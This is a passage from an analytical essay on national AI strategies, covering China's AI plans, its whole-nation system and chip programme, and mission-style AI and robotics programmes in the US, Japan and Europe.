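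But Chinese AI policy was already under way by then. In 2015 the State Council issued guidelines for "Internet+", a campaign to spread internet technology through the economy. A three-year AI plan followed in May 2016, two months after the match, with the stated purpose of carrying out those guidelines. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, published a translation as *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*. The 2017 plan cites the 2016 one as part of the foundation on which China was building. *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) points out that China's technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets.

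It is unclear when officials began drafting the 2017 plan, and a firm date would settle much of the question. According to Synced (2020), a survey published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2020 by researchers at 12 Chinese AI institutions gives the plan's period as 2015 to 2030, which would put its beginnings before either match. The 2015 date may be the result of rounding to 15 years, or of counting earlier policies as part of the same effort.

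Pan's article is better evidence of where the plan's ideas came from. He proposed that China focus on five kinds of AI: systems that learn from big data, systems that combine the knowledge of online crowds, "cross-media" systems that work with text, images and sound together, hybrids of human and machine, and autonomous machines. The same five fields appear in the plan's targets for 2020. Pan mentioned AlphaGo as a breakthrough that had raised expectations and an example of what could be done with big data, but he explained the timing mainly by a change in the "information environment". He argued that AI had failed in the past when it did not suit the environment of its day, and that smartphones, sensors, online commerce and abundant data had now changed that environment. China, with more than 330 cities building "intelligent city" systems, had a particular need for the technology.

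Officials gave similar reasons. Wang Zhigang, the vice minister of science and technology, credited the internet, big data, supercomputers and neuroscience with bringing about a new generation of AI, according to Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017). The plan's opening survey of China's strategic situation lists the same developments and does not mention Go. It also describes the major developed countries as issuing AI strategies to seize the initiative. The drafters may well have had in mind the 58-page paper on AI that the Obama administration published in October 2016, but the passage names no country, so this is a guess.

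This silence about AlphaGo is weaker evidence than it looks, because a government that had blocked coverage of Ke's defeat was unlikely to announce that a Western company had frightened it into action. The professors' original claim that the matches played a role is modest and quite plausible. The matches may have won over politicians whom the researchers had not yet persuaded, or brought forward a decision that was coming anyway. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that China had no AI strategy until a machine won at Go.

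Lee reports that Chinese venture capitalists supplied 48% of the world's AI venture funding in 2017, overtaking the Americans for the first time. He describes this as a response to the government's call, but more than half of that year had passed before the government published its plan.

### China's shock as an argument for an American surge

In late 2017 Gregory C. Allen, then an adjunct fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* on the Council on Foreign Relations' website. He argued that Sputnik had such an effect on Americans because they learned from it both that rocketry was a critical technology and that they were behind in it. In Allen's view, China had learned the same two lessons about AI from AlphaGo, while the United States had learned neither because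 it was still ahead.

Allen therefore wanted "a surge of focus and funding" comparable to the one that launched the space race, but without the event that had made that surge possible. He complained that the Trump administration's budget cut the National Science Foundation's AI funding by 10%. He wrote that it might take a Sputnik moment to persuade the military and the technology industry, but that a country that waited for one would probably act too late. (Many Americans thought one had arrived in 2025, with the Chinese company DeepSeek.) His article also gave 2025 as the year by which China planned to lead the world, when the plan's target was 2030.

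If AlphaGo was Sputnik, the West was in the position of the Soviet Union, which launched first but lost the race to the Moon. A reader who knew how that race ended could conclude that China's humiliation was bad news for America. Allen drew on a warning that Eric Schmidt, the chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, had given the United States the month before. AlphaGo, a program from Schmidt's own company, had helped to spur the rival he warned about.

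In *"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race* (2020), Garvey compares the alarm about China with the alarm of 1983 over Japan's Fifth Generation project. He treats the response to Japan as the first contest of its kind. Western governments started large programmes, including a European one worth $1.5 billion and a British one worth $500 million. After Japan's effort failed, Garvey writes, hardly anyone held the Western programmes to the same standard. Japan had made no plans to sell any products from its project, let alone to dominate the world economy, whereas China had published its intention to lead the world in AI by 2030. Garvey thought that this threat "may have some substance behind it".

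### A warning about race rhetoric

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, a 2018 conference paper, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge objected to the language of a race. They argued that talk of a race for AI supremacy carries risks whether or not anyone is seriously pursuing one. It can encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, and make conflict between states more likely. They urged researchers to describe AI development in ways that would favour cooperation. They accepted that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes, including China's announcement of its goals.

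Allison's paper took the opposing view that the competition was real and that the United States "can and must win" it. It called China a "full-spectrum peer competitor" in commercial and military uses of AI. Chinese teams had taken the top five places in a 2018 facial recognition contest, and China had filed two and a half times as many AI patents as the United States that year. Tencent's payment service had 900 million users in China, against 22 million for Apple's in the United States. On this view, dropping the word "race" would not have slowed China and might have left Americans complacent.

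These figures show that China was a serious competitor, but many of them measure how widely people used existing technology. The paper said that the United States would have the advantage if the next decade's progress came from breakthroughs on the scale of deep learning, the method behind AlphaGo. The existence of a competitor also does not answer Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worried about how people behave once they believe they are in a race. Allison and his co-author shared some of that concern. They listed the dangers of an unconstrained AI arms race among the unanswered questions, and recalled that some of the people who built the atomic bomb later worked to prevent nuclear war.

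They also noticed a difficulty in copying the bomb project. Governments had led the discovery, development and deployment of nuclear weapons, whereas private companies and universities were creating AI. They wrote that the armed forces of both countries were "essentially playing catch-up".

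## China's whole-nation system, from the atomic bomb to AI

China has its own precedent for a crash programme, so its leaders do not need an American one. "Two Bombs, One Satellite", as the government has called it since 1999, produced an atomic bomb in 1964, a hydrogen bomb in 1967 and a satellite in 1970. It is the best-known success of the method that the State Council invoked in its 2017 AI plan.

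### Two Bombs, One Satellite

China began this work in the mid-1950s, when it was poor and had only a rudimentary scientific base. *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development* (Cheung, 2025) explains that the leadership could afford only a few projects and spent mainly on strategic deterrence. Then China split with the Soviet Union, its main source of technical knowledge. In 1962 the Communist Party set up a Central Special Commission under Premier Zhou Enlai, who answered to Mao Zedong and the party's top leaders. Because Zhou also ran the government, he could make rival bureaucracies work together. *Reorganization of China's Science and Technology System* (Naughton, Cheung and colleagues, 2023) reports that the commission coordinated 26 ministries and 900 organisations.

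Accounts differ on how original the work was. Naughton and colleagues describe China's past mobilisations as heavily reliant on absorbing and reverse-engineering foreign technology. Cheung, a co-author, later wrote that this was true of Chinese science in general under Mao, but that the weapons scientists mostly had to innovate because they could not get foreign know-how. He adds that China produced few of the weapons it had designed. This matters for AI because a method that is good at copying may be less useful to a country that wants to invent something first.

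Spending on such programmes fell sharply after Mao, when Deng Xiaoping prioritised economic growth, but the leadership returned to the method whenever it felt threatened. It set up a second commission in 1989, after Western countries cut off China's access to advanced technology in response to the Tiananmen Square crackdown, and a third body after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Naughton and colleagues count the Central Science and Technology Commission, which the party created in 2023, as the fourth such body.

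### The old system and the new one

The Chinese term for this way of working is *juguo tizhi*, the "whole-nation system". The government picks a goal, assembles the best people and equipment from wherever they are, and subordinates everyone involved to it. Chinese speakers also use the term for the selection and training of Olympic athletes.

The "new whole-nation system" (*xinxing juguo tizhi*) adapts this to an economy with large private companies. Science ministry officials held a seminar on it in Shanghai in 2011, before President Xi Jinping took power, to speed up 16 national "megaprojects". The party leadership and the State Council used the term in a joint document the next year, and Xi took it up in 2015. In October 2019 the party's Central Committee made the system an official objective. The United States had put the electronics company Huawei on a trade blacklist earlier that year,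 which gave the party a more pressing reason to want Chinese substitutes for foreign technology. The Jamestown Foundation's *How Xi’s ‘New National System’ Centralizes Innovation to Counter Tech Containment* dates the system's formal introduction to around 2019 and credits Xi with it.

In September 2022, a party commission chaired by Xi adopted a resolution on improving the system. The published excerpts define the system as a way to organise joint work on "key core technologies" and bottlenecks. The market was to have the decisive role in allocating resources, and the new element was "better integration between a proactive government and an efficient market". In practice, the party chooses the goals, while companies take part in the work and compete for some of it.

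Chinese scholars have warned against applying the whole-nation system too broadly. Li Zhe, of a government-affiliated research academy, argued that it generally does not suit technologies that companies develop for a competitive market, or basic research that scientists pursue freely. By that test, advanced chips that China cannot buy are an obvious candidate for the system, but chatbots are not, because dozens of companies are already competing to sell them.

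Readers of English can easily miss how often Chinese officials use the phrase, because translators variously render it as the "new-style whole-of-nation system", the "new national system" and the "new structure for leveraging national capabilities". The official English version of a 2025 speech, in Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025), uses "the new system for mobilizing the resources nationwide".

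### How the system works

The Central Science and Technology Commission is at the top of the system. It replaced four lower-ranking groups and, as a party body, outranks the ministries. It sets strategy, chooses major research projects, allocates resources to the national laboratories and coordinates civilian and military research. The science ministry serves as its secretariat. In June 2024 it emerged that the commission's director was Ding Xuexiang, a former materials researcher who had spent ten years as Xi's chief of staff. The party has not published a list of the other members. By mid-2024, more than ten provinces had set up their own commissions.

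A project under the new system starts with a target, most often a finished product. The government puts one organisation, usually a state-owned company or a research institute, in charge of a consortium of laboratories, universities and businesses. The participants' incentives change to fit the task. A research institute, for example, earns rewards for meeting technical targets, and its academic papers count for less. The lead organisation can subcontract parts of the work to small specialist firms. For some problems, officials publish the task and invite anyone to propose a solution, which they call "unveiling the list". Policy banks and state-backed investment funds supply money. Groenewegen-Lau (2024), in *Whole-of-Nation Innovation*, mentions China's national chip investment fund as one of the system's precedents.

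Naughton and colleagues give the example of a 2022 consortium for making gallium nitride devices, which handle high-frequency signals in 5G base stations and military equipment. A state-owned electronics group led 21 participants: four national innovation centres, four of its own research institutes, two universities and 11 companies. Only two of the companies were private. That is a small share for a system whose novelty is supposed to be the role of the market, though one consortium may not be typical.

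It is also doubtful how much the system concentrates resources. Cheung counts two dozen national consortia, but Zhejiang province alone announced plans for 50 between 2023 and 2027. Some local governments asked citizens to help find technologies that could be designated emergency bottlenecks. Groenewegen-Lau notes that other researchers have identified about 50 technologies the state appears to be focusing on, and considers this far too many for real concentration. Data on research funding, investment, papers and patents show no clear order of priority either. On this view, the Olympic programme is a better comparison than the bomb. The state trains many contenders, holds local contests and backs the winners, judging contenders by exports instead of medals.

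The main difficulty with this argument is that a shortlist could exist without outsiders seeing it. The government generally treats the details of its consortia as classified, and it never published its science plan for 2021 to 2035.

### Applying the system to AI, 2017–2026

The government added AI to its list of megaprojects in 2017, but its advisers did not treat human-level AI as a near-term target. In 2018 Tan Tieniu, a computer-vision researcher and senior official of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, lectured the standing committee of China's legislature on AI. He told the members that human-level machine intelligence was the field's "grand ultimate goal" but that general AI was still at its starting stage. He blamed several of the field's past slumps on unrealistic targets and urged the country to set reasonable goals in stages (Tan 2018, translated in *Read What Top Chinese Officials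 Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*).

The Politburo, the party's leading body of about two dozen people, held a study session on AI in October 2018 and did not hold another until 25 April 2025. By then ChatGPT had appeared, the United States had restricted China's access to advanced chips, and the start-up DeepSeek had drawn international attention with its models. Xi told the second session that China must "give full play" to the new whole-nation system, rely on itself and orient its work strongly towards applications. He wanted it to concentrate on high-end chips and basic software, and to build AI hardware and software that it could control without foreign help. According to the full translation of Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), he also called for an innovation system led by companies. He warned of "unprecedented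 risks and challenges" and asked for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

The "AI Plus" policy followed in August. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025) aims to bring AI into nearly every industry and part of society by 2035. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese technical standards, its targets are more than 70% adoption of new AI applications such as agents by 2027, more than 90% by 2030, and an "intelligent economy and society" by 2035. The State Council also encouraged open-source AI and research along several technical paths. Ministries then issued plans for particular sectors. The manufacturing plan, which CSET translated as *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, provides for 1,000 model enterprises.

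In March 2026 the legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reported that the plan promised "extraordinary measures" to help China lead in AI, quantum technology and other fields. The chapter headings in Euclera's English translation, *15th Five Year Plan*, suggest the balance the government wanted. One part of the plan covers technological self-reliance, and it includes a chapter on mastering key core technologies and another on strengthening the dominant position of companies in innovation.

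The plan was also the first important national policy document to mention AGI, according to Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026). The mention was brief. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* found that many passages on development repeated AI Plus almost word for word, and concluded that Beijing was still more interested in near-term uses.

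On 1 December 2026 Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) cited government data that put the "overall penetration rate" of AI in key industries above 80%. More than 30 national bases were by then testing industrial uses of AI, and an official named mining, work at heights and disaster response as priorities for the next projects. The 80% figure may not measure the same thing as the AI Plus targets, so it may not show early success against them. A factory might count towards the 80% because it uses one AI tool to inspect parts, even if little else there has changed.

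### Chips, and a "Manhattan Project" in Shenzhen

Semiconductors are a harder test of the system, since a chip either works or does not. In 2018 a newspaper close to the science ministry listed 35 "chokepoint" technologies that foreigners controlled, including chips and the lithography machines that print circuits on them. Five years later Chinese media counted only 14. That is impressive if true, but the count is China's own, and the items on the list varied widely in importance. In 2019 the Chinese Academy of Engineering placed integrated circuits among the five industrial sectors, out of 26, where China trailed the world's leaders the most, and a 2023 assessment projected that all five would still be behind in 2030, as Cheung reports.

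More recent figures are mixed too. *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* (Lee, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the most advanced chip made in China in late 2025, which Huawei designed for its best phone, performed like the chip in a three-year-old flagship Android phone. Chinese toolmakers outsell the American company KLA in etching and deposition, two other steps in making chips. But China makes about five lithography machines a year, while the Dutch company ASML makes 130, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, September 2026) reported that the leading Chinese lithography machine still depends on lenses from the German firm Zeiss.

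The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which only ASML has mastered, and ASML has never sold an EUV machine to China. In December 2025 Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* revealed that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. People with knowledge of the project called it China's version of the Manhattan Project, and the comparison is unusually close. The government runs the project under a chip strategy that Ding Xuexiang oversees. Huawei coordinates companies and state institutes that employ thousands of engineers. Former ASML staff work at the laboratory under false names, and Huawei keeps its chip teams apart so that none knows what the others are doing. China had offered semiconductor experts from abroad signing bonuses starting at three to five million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000).

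The machine fills almost a whole factory floor, while ASML's is about the size of a school bus. It produces the right kind of light but had made no working chips by the time of the report and, according to James, still hadn't by August 2026. The government wants chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. ASML took nearly two decades to get from its first prototype to commercial chips.

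The Shenzhen engineers have a large advantage over anyone trying to build AGI because they know their goal is achievable. About 100 recent graduates spend almost all their time taking apart old ASML machines, each at a desk with a camera filming the work. The project nearly meets John McCarthy's condition for an Apollo-style project, that its managers can plan the work without waiting for a scientific discovery.

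The cost of all this is much harder to establish than the results, so nobody outside the government can say how much money China has wasted on chips. Chinese innovation more broadly shows signs of inefficiency. Groenewegen-Lau points out that China's growing output of highly cited papers and patents has not brought a matching rise in productivity. Chinese organisations are good at early research and very good at mass production, but weak at turning inventions into products. The government's effort to stop manufacturing from shrinking as a share of the economy was also costly. The share rose by 1.1% in 2021 and 0.3% in 2022, while debts rose sharply.

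### Is there a Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI?

Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025), a summary of the Reuters investigation, added "AI" to the slogan in its headline. The addition is understandable, because AI needs advanced chips, but copying a Dutch chipmaking machine is a different project from building AGI.

Most public evidence suggests that China has no state AGI project. After the Politburo session of April 2025, the researcher Kristy Loke wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* that China's government believed it could win the competition with the United States through AI adoption, and had chosen not to put key resources behind "handpicked AGI champions". Helen Toner, of CSET, noted that the official account of the session did not mention large language models, let alone AGI, and that the professor who lectured the Politburo came from an older school of AI research.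 DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund and owed little to any state plan. Loke saw no sign that its success had changed the government's strategy.

The openness of Chinese AI companies is another reason to doubt that China is running a secret race to AGI, since it would be odd for a government to let companies publish the results. They have released many of their best models for anyone to download, and the State Council has encouraged it. In 2026 the start-up Moonshot gave away Kimi K3, which had 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training.

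Other specialists in the same forum read the session differently. Paul Triolo thought Chinese leaders saw falling behind in AI as an existential threat, and summed up their attitude as "game on for AI supremacy". Johanna Costigan disputed the common assumption that the party would never permit AGI for fear of losing control of it. She thought officials tacitly favoured AGI, provided it was economically useful and had basic safeguards. Both views make a central project easier to imagine, though neither depends on there being one.

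There are also signs of tighter state direction. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026) reported that the leadership had pressed AI laboratories to use Chinese hardware but had not put the same pressure on how they train their models, even though several had been accused of large-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). State media have also begun to treat private successes as national ones. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), an article in the party-run Global Times, called Kimi K3 a member of the "China team". That label came after the company's success and does not show that the state directed the work.

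A secret AGI programme remains possible. China's science minister said in 2024 that the new commission had approved several major national projects, but by late 2025 the government had announced only one of them, on minerals deep underground. The Shenzhen laboratory also stayed hidden for years, although Western governments were watching Chinese lithography closely. Still, a serious AGI programme would probably need enormous numbers of advanced chips, which China lacks most. If the leadership wants such a programme later, a crash effort on chips would be a sensible way to start.

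The evidence up to December 2026 indicates that China has something like a Manhattan Project for chipmaking tools, but not for AI models. There, companies compete, the government chooses priorities and increasingly the hardware, and a national campaign aims to get the technology into factories, mines and hospitals.

### Each side as the other's argument

American advocates of mobilisation often assume that China is already mobilised. In 2024 the USCC recommended a Manhattan-style programme to reach AGI, and Sam Altman had reportedly told intelligence officials years earlier that China was running one. Cheung, who teaches at the University of California, San Diego, makes a more careful argument based on China's institutions. He thinks the Chinese model could make the country a formidable challenger, and that it may overtake the United States sooner if Washington keeps cutting research funds.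 He wants the United States to spend more and to put science and technology policy under a cabinet-level department.

Cheung's proposal is stronger than Altman's claim because it does not depend on a Chinese AGI project. But it assumes that the Chinese system works, and the record in chips is not good enough to settle whether it does. The reasoning is also somewhat circular, since Chinese officials built up the new system largely in response to American export controls, and its growth now serves as a reason for the United States to centralise in turn.

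Chinese writers use American programmes in much the same way. In his 2018 lecture Tan told legislators that the major developed countries had made AI a national strategy, and he borrowed a three-stage history of the field from DARPA. In 2022 the scholar Zhu Changhai used Apollo to show how the new whole-nation system could organise a consortium, with the government as general contractor and a lead organisation dividing the work and taking bids. Zhu chose an American example because the details of China's own consortia were mostly secret.

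## Moonshots and missions in national AI strategies

European governments and Japan also looked to Apollo as a model, years before a 2025 proposal for an American Apollo programme to build AGI. They cared less about beating a rival than about Apollo's public goal, its deadline and the industries it had supposedly created. The economist Mariana Mazzucato, of University College London, supplied much of the theory. Her version of the comparison emphasised openness and public benefit, in contrast to the Manhattan Project's association with secrecy and a weapon. But governments that applied this language to AI often left out a single target that anyone could check, which had made Apollo easy to judge.

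### Mazzucato's case for missions

Economists usually justify public spending on research as a remedy for market failure, since companies underinvest in research when others can share its benefits. In *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013), Mazzucato argued that governments had gone further, taking risks that private investors avoided and creating new markets. Her best-known example was the iPhone, whose internet connection, GPS and touchscreen all originated in publicly funded research. She wanted the state to choose a direction for innovation openly, and to share in the profits when its investments succeeded.

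The European Commission then asked Mazzucato how to guide its next research programme. In *Mission-Oriented Research & Innovation in the European Union* (2018), she defined mission-oriented policies as those that use frontier knowledge to reach specific goals. A mission is narrower than a challenge and wider than a research project. For example, "a plastic-free ocean" is a mission within the challenge of looking after the oceans. Projects under it might develop new materials, improve recycling or remove waste from the water.

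She set five criteria. A mission should matter to a large part of society, and it should have a measurable target and a deadline. It should be ambitious but feasible. It should involve several disciplines, industries and kinds of organisation, and it should leave more than one route open, because some will fail.

This differs from funding a sector. A government that funds its AI sector pays AI companies and laboratories, and can claim success whenever they grow. A government with a health mission might pay AI developers as well as nutritionists, drug companies or transport planners, and it succeeds only if people's health improves. Mazzucato advised governments to pick problems instead of sectors or technologies. She wrote in Social Europe that this also makes industrial policy harder for particular sectors to capture, though lobbyists can still try to influence which problems a government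 picks.

By these criteria, "a mission for AI" is an awkward idea, because AI is a technology, not a problem to solve. Mazzucato accepted that quantum computing could be the subject of a mission if the government framed it around a social benefit such as better cyber security. The same presumably applies to AI.

She took much of this from Apollo, starting with Kennedy's goal, which had a deadline and could be checked. The programme needed advances in food, medicine, materials and electronics as well as rockets, and many of its smaller projects failed. She also credited Apollo with spin-offs such as the integrated circuit, though engineers had invented it before Kennedy set the goal, and Apollo helped mainly by buying it in bulk. In *Mission Economy* (2021), a book-length version of the argument, she added lessons from NASA's dealings with its contractors. The agency kept enough expertise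 in-house to know what it was buying, and she feared that governments that relied on consultants were losing that ability.

### The Moon and the ghetto

The American economist Richard Nelson had raised the main difficulty with such missions in 1977. In *The Moon and the Ghetto*, he asked why a country that could land people on the Moon could not deal with poverty, illiteracy and slums. He partly blamed politics, but thought the deeper reason was that science and technology alone could not solve such problems. In *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited* (2011), he contrasted medicine with education. Doctors had learned to prevent or cure many diseases that used to kill people, while methods of teaching children had improved little. Governments spend heavily on both, so a lack of money or will cannot be the whole explanation.

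Mazzucato accepts much of this. She wrote that society's challenges are more complex than going to the Moon, "which was mainly a technical feat", and that they also require regulation, political judgment and citizen involvement. She thinks a well-designed mission can combine these. That is a fair answer where people know roughly what works but have failed to organise it, though it is weaker where nobody knows what works, because setting a deadline does not supply the missing knowledge.

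One of her examples was Germany's *Energiewende*, or energy transition, which aimed to end the use of nuclear power by 2022. It had prompted steelmakers to try turning waste gas into useful chemicals. But a government can meet a nuclear target by ordering power stations to close, a method that would not work for a goal such as getting children to learn. Mazzucato also noted that the transition became a mission only after the Fukushima disaster of 2011, much as Apollo had followed Sputnik. Even civilian calls for a mission may therefore depend on a shock.

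Reviewing *Mission Economy* in the Financial Times, the economist John Kay argued that Apollo succeeded because its objective was specific, the basic science was already understood and politicians were committed enough to tolerate overspending. The point about the science echoes John McCarthy's objection to an Apollo-style project for AI. In *The Myth of the Entrepreneurial State* (2020), Alberto Mingardi and Deirdre McCloskey objected that funding early research is not the same as directing innovation; the people who funded GPS, for example, were not planning a smartphone.

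Mazzucato can accept the point about GPS, since she describes innovation as serendipitous and wants governments to set the goal but not the way to reach it. Her treatment of failure is harder to defend. She insists that it must be possible to tell definitively whether a mission has met its goal, but she also allows that one that falls short may count as a partial success if it benefits the wider economy. Almost any large research programme produces something useful. Issues in Science and Technology's *Are Moonshots Giant Leaps of Faith?* asks the stricter question of whether the benefits of such programmes have been in proportion to their cost.

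### MICrONS, the "Apollo Project of the Brain"

In 2016 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, put $100 million into Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks, or MICrONS. Scientific American's *The U.S. Government Launches a $100-Million "Apollo Project of the Brain"* compared the programme to Apollo in its headline without attributing the comparison to anyone. An announcement of Harvard's $28 million share was titled *New 'moonshot' effort to understand the brain brings AI closer to reality* (2016). Adjusted for inflation, the whole programme cost less than a thousandth as much as Apollo.

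IARPA wanted to improve AI by copying the brain more closely. The neural networks of the time needed thousands of labelled pictures to learn what a dog looked like, while a person needed one or two. The agency wanted software that could generalise from a single photograph or a single record of a cyberattack. Three teams had five years to study a cubic millimetre of rodent cortex, containing about 100,000 neurons. They planned to record the neurons firing while the animal looked at things and learned, then trace the connections between the neurons. Two teams would trace them by cutting the tissue into extremely thin slices and photographing the slices under electron microscopes. The third hoped to label each neuron with its own DNA barcode, which nobody had yet done successfully.

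Computer scientists would then turn the findings into algorithms. Jacob Vogelstein, who managed the programme, said that any theory of how the brain computes leaves the programmer with millions of choices. Measurements from a real brain would narrow these down.

The mathematician David Mumford, who was not involved, praised the mapping but was more sceptical about transferring the results to AI. Jeff Lichtman, the Harvard neuroscientist in charge of slicing the tissue, said of the project, "What comes out of it—no matter what—it's not a failure." That attitude is reasonable for exploratory science, but NASA could not have taken it if Apollo had failed to land on the Moon.

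Mumford was largely right. In April 2025 the researchers published ten papers and a map of 523 million connections among 200,000 cells, the most detailed wiring diagram of a mammalian brain to date, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*. Anyone can use the data, although the programme began in the intelligence world. The gains for AI were much smaller. The programme had aimed for human-like performance from very few examples. IARPA's *MICrONS* page reports that an algorithm informed by the brain outperformed the state of the art for the first time in 2019, and that the teams finally delivered algorithms that coped better with noise in difficult images.

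The NIH initiative's director, John Ngai, wrote in 2025 that the work would "likely" inform AI models. By then AI companies had used bigger networks and much more data, rather than a map of the cortex, to build systems that could learn a new task from a few examples. MICrONS succeeded as neuroscience, but as an Apollo project for AI it took the wrong approach.

### Japan's ten moonshots

Japan made "moonshot" an official category of research. Its government designed the Moonshot Research and Development Program in December 2018 to succeed the five-year ImPACT scheme. *Basic Approach to the Moonshot Research and Development Program* (2018), issued by the two government bodies that set the program's goals, says that some ImPACT projects had lacked boldness. Officials were also worried about competition. The Cabinet Office's *About Moonshot Research and Development Program* notes that Europe,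 the United States and China were spending far more than Japan on high-risk research.

Global Government Forum's *Japan sets out its goals in $1bn technological research programme* describes 25 candidate goals for the programme, including the automation of all farming, forestry and fishing jobs by 2040. The government had settled on nine by late 2021 and later added a tenth, on fusion energy. The ten goals include freeing people from the limits of body, brain, space and time, taming typhoons, building a general-purpose quantum computer and increasing peace of mind. One goal is due in 2040 and the rest in 2050. Kennedy's deadline was near enough that he could expect voters to remember the promise, whereas few of the ministers who approved Japan's goals will be in office when they fall due.

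The Japanese Cabinet Office's *Overview of the Moonshot Research and Development Program* (2022) puts the initial budget at ¥100 billion, or about $1 billion, and closes with Kennedy's line "We choose to go to the Moon". The Japan Science and Technology Agency, which runs seven of the program's ten goals, reported in 2025 that its fund had grown to ¥315 billion by May of that year. Kennedy's first estimate for the Moon landing alone was many times larger, even before adjusting for inflation.

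The design resembles Mazzucato's. For each goal, a programme director manages a portfolio of competing projects, accepts that some will fail and moves money between them at set reviews. In the fifth year the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation, a body within the Cabinet Office, decides whether to continue. The resemblance may not be a coincidence, since the Cabinet Office's Moonshot pages include a European Commission paper, Georghiou's *Mission-Oriented Research and Innovation Policy* (2018).

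### Testing the robot goal

Goal 3, the part of the programme most concerned with AI, calls for robots that learn by themselves, adapt to their surroundings and act alongside people by 2050. Four questions help show whether a goal like this is a mission or only an aspiration: does it have a date, who is responsible for it, how much money is there, and how would anyone know it had succeeded?

| Question | Goal 3 since the review of November 2025 | Verdict |
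|---|---|---|
| Is there a dated goal? | By 2030, a prototype humanoid that completes a series of tasks in a particular setting with human help, and could attract private investment. By 2050, robots with at least human physical ability that "grow" with their owners | Clear for 2030, vague for 2050 |
| Who is responsible? | A named programme director, appointed by JST. The council decides whether the goal continues | Clear |
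| What is the budget? | Up to ¥13.7 billion over five years for 14 projects, with more under discussion | Clear, but small |
| How would anyone know it had worked? | Public targets for demonstrations in 2028 and 2030 | Partly clear, because the teams choose their own tasks |

Goal 3 does better on this test than most AI strategies would, but only after a substantial rewrite. The Cabinet Office's *Moonshot Goal 3* lists the three original targets for 2030: a robot that over 90% of people would feel comfortable with under certain conditions, one that could help solve specific scientific problems, and one that could work unattended, under human supervision, in particular circumstances.

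The council's draft *Fifth-Year Evaluation of the Moonshot Program (Goal 3)* (2025) found steady progress towards all three targets but deleted them. It explained that the field had changed since 2020 because American and Chinese developers had begun connecting generative AI to humanoid robots and testing them in factories and warehouses. Japan would now concentrate on general-purpose humanoids. The deletion removed the goal's only numerical target, 90%, so the original plan will not be tested against it.

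Outside reviewers had been less satisfied than the council. *Goal 3* (2026), a presentation by the programme's new director, the roboticist Yasuo Kuniyoshi, reports that they gave five of the eight existing projects the top grade but considered the whole programme's prospects partly uncertain. The projects had produced good results separately, but few people had tried to combine them. This is a serious criticism because the main purpose of a moonshot is to combine separate efforts.

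Kuniyoshi reopened the competition and chose 14 of 53 applicants. In the call for proposals, *Moonshot Goal3 PD's policy*, he gave the example of a test in which a robot told to dress someone would have to fetch the clothes, unfold them, help the person into them and fasten the buttons, even if the clothes were in the wrong place or a sleeve was inside out. Extensive training on one action would not count. One chosen team, at Waseda University, wants its robot to be able to change a care patient's nappy by 2030. The programme as a whole should by then have a prototype that can finish jobs in at least two kinds of workplace when items are missing or have moved.

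This is much closer to a Moon landing than "robots that coexist with people", since an observer can see whether the patient is clean and dressed, but "with human help" is still open to wide interpretation. The council's willingness to replace its targets is hard to judge. It was sensible to respond to developments in the United States and China, and Mazzucato herself recommends redefining a mission when its milestones show the need, but a programme that can rewrite its targets halfway through is very unlikely to miss them.

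### Missions and money in Europe

In 2021 the European Union adopted five research missions, on cancer, adaptation to climate change, oceans and waters, climate-neutral cities, and soil. None is about AI, which fits Mazzucato's advice to build missions around problems. Science|Business had reported that each would receive €5 billion to €10 billion, but VoxEU's *Low funding jeopardises European Commission's innovation missions* warned that the funding would be too low.

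National AI strategies followed Mazzucato's advice less closely. In March 2018 President Emmanuel Macron announced €1.5 billion of public money for AI in France by 2022, after a report by the mathematician and legislator Cédric Villani. The strategy made Inria, the national computing institute, responsible for research and gave priority to health, transport, the environment and defence. It also shared the emphasis on openness in civilian rhetoric, and Macron promised to publish algorithms that the government used. But the strategy did not commit France to a specific achievement by a given date, so by Mazzucato's definition it was mostly support for a sector, with some preferred uses.

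Britain came closer with its 2017 industrial strategy, which made AI and data one of four "grand challenges". Mazzucato helped to lead a commission on turning these into missions. In May 2018 the prime minister, Theresa May, proposed using AI and data to diagnose cancer earlier, so that within 15 years 22,000 fewer people a year would die within five years of their diagnosis. This made AI a means of reaching a measurable health target. The next government dropped the industrial strategy in 2021, when the mission still had 12 years to run. Apollo was unusual in surviving Kennedy's death and two changes of president.

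### A "CERN for AI"

Some researchers preferred another physics project, CERN, as a model. In 2017 the American cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for an international AI laboratory like CERN, and in 2018 a network of European AI researchers called CLAIRE began campaigning for a shared European centre. CERN differs sharply from the Manhattan Project because its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. Many governments jointly fund machines that none of them would build alone, and physicists from around the world propose experiments to run on them.

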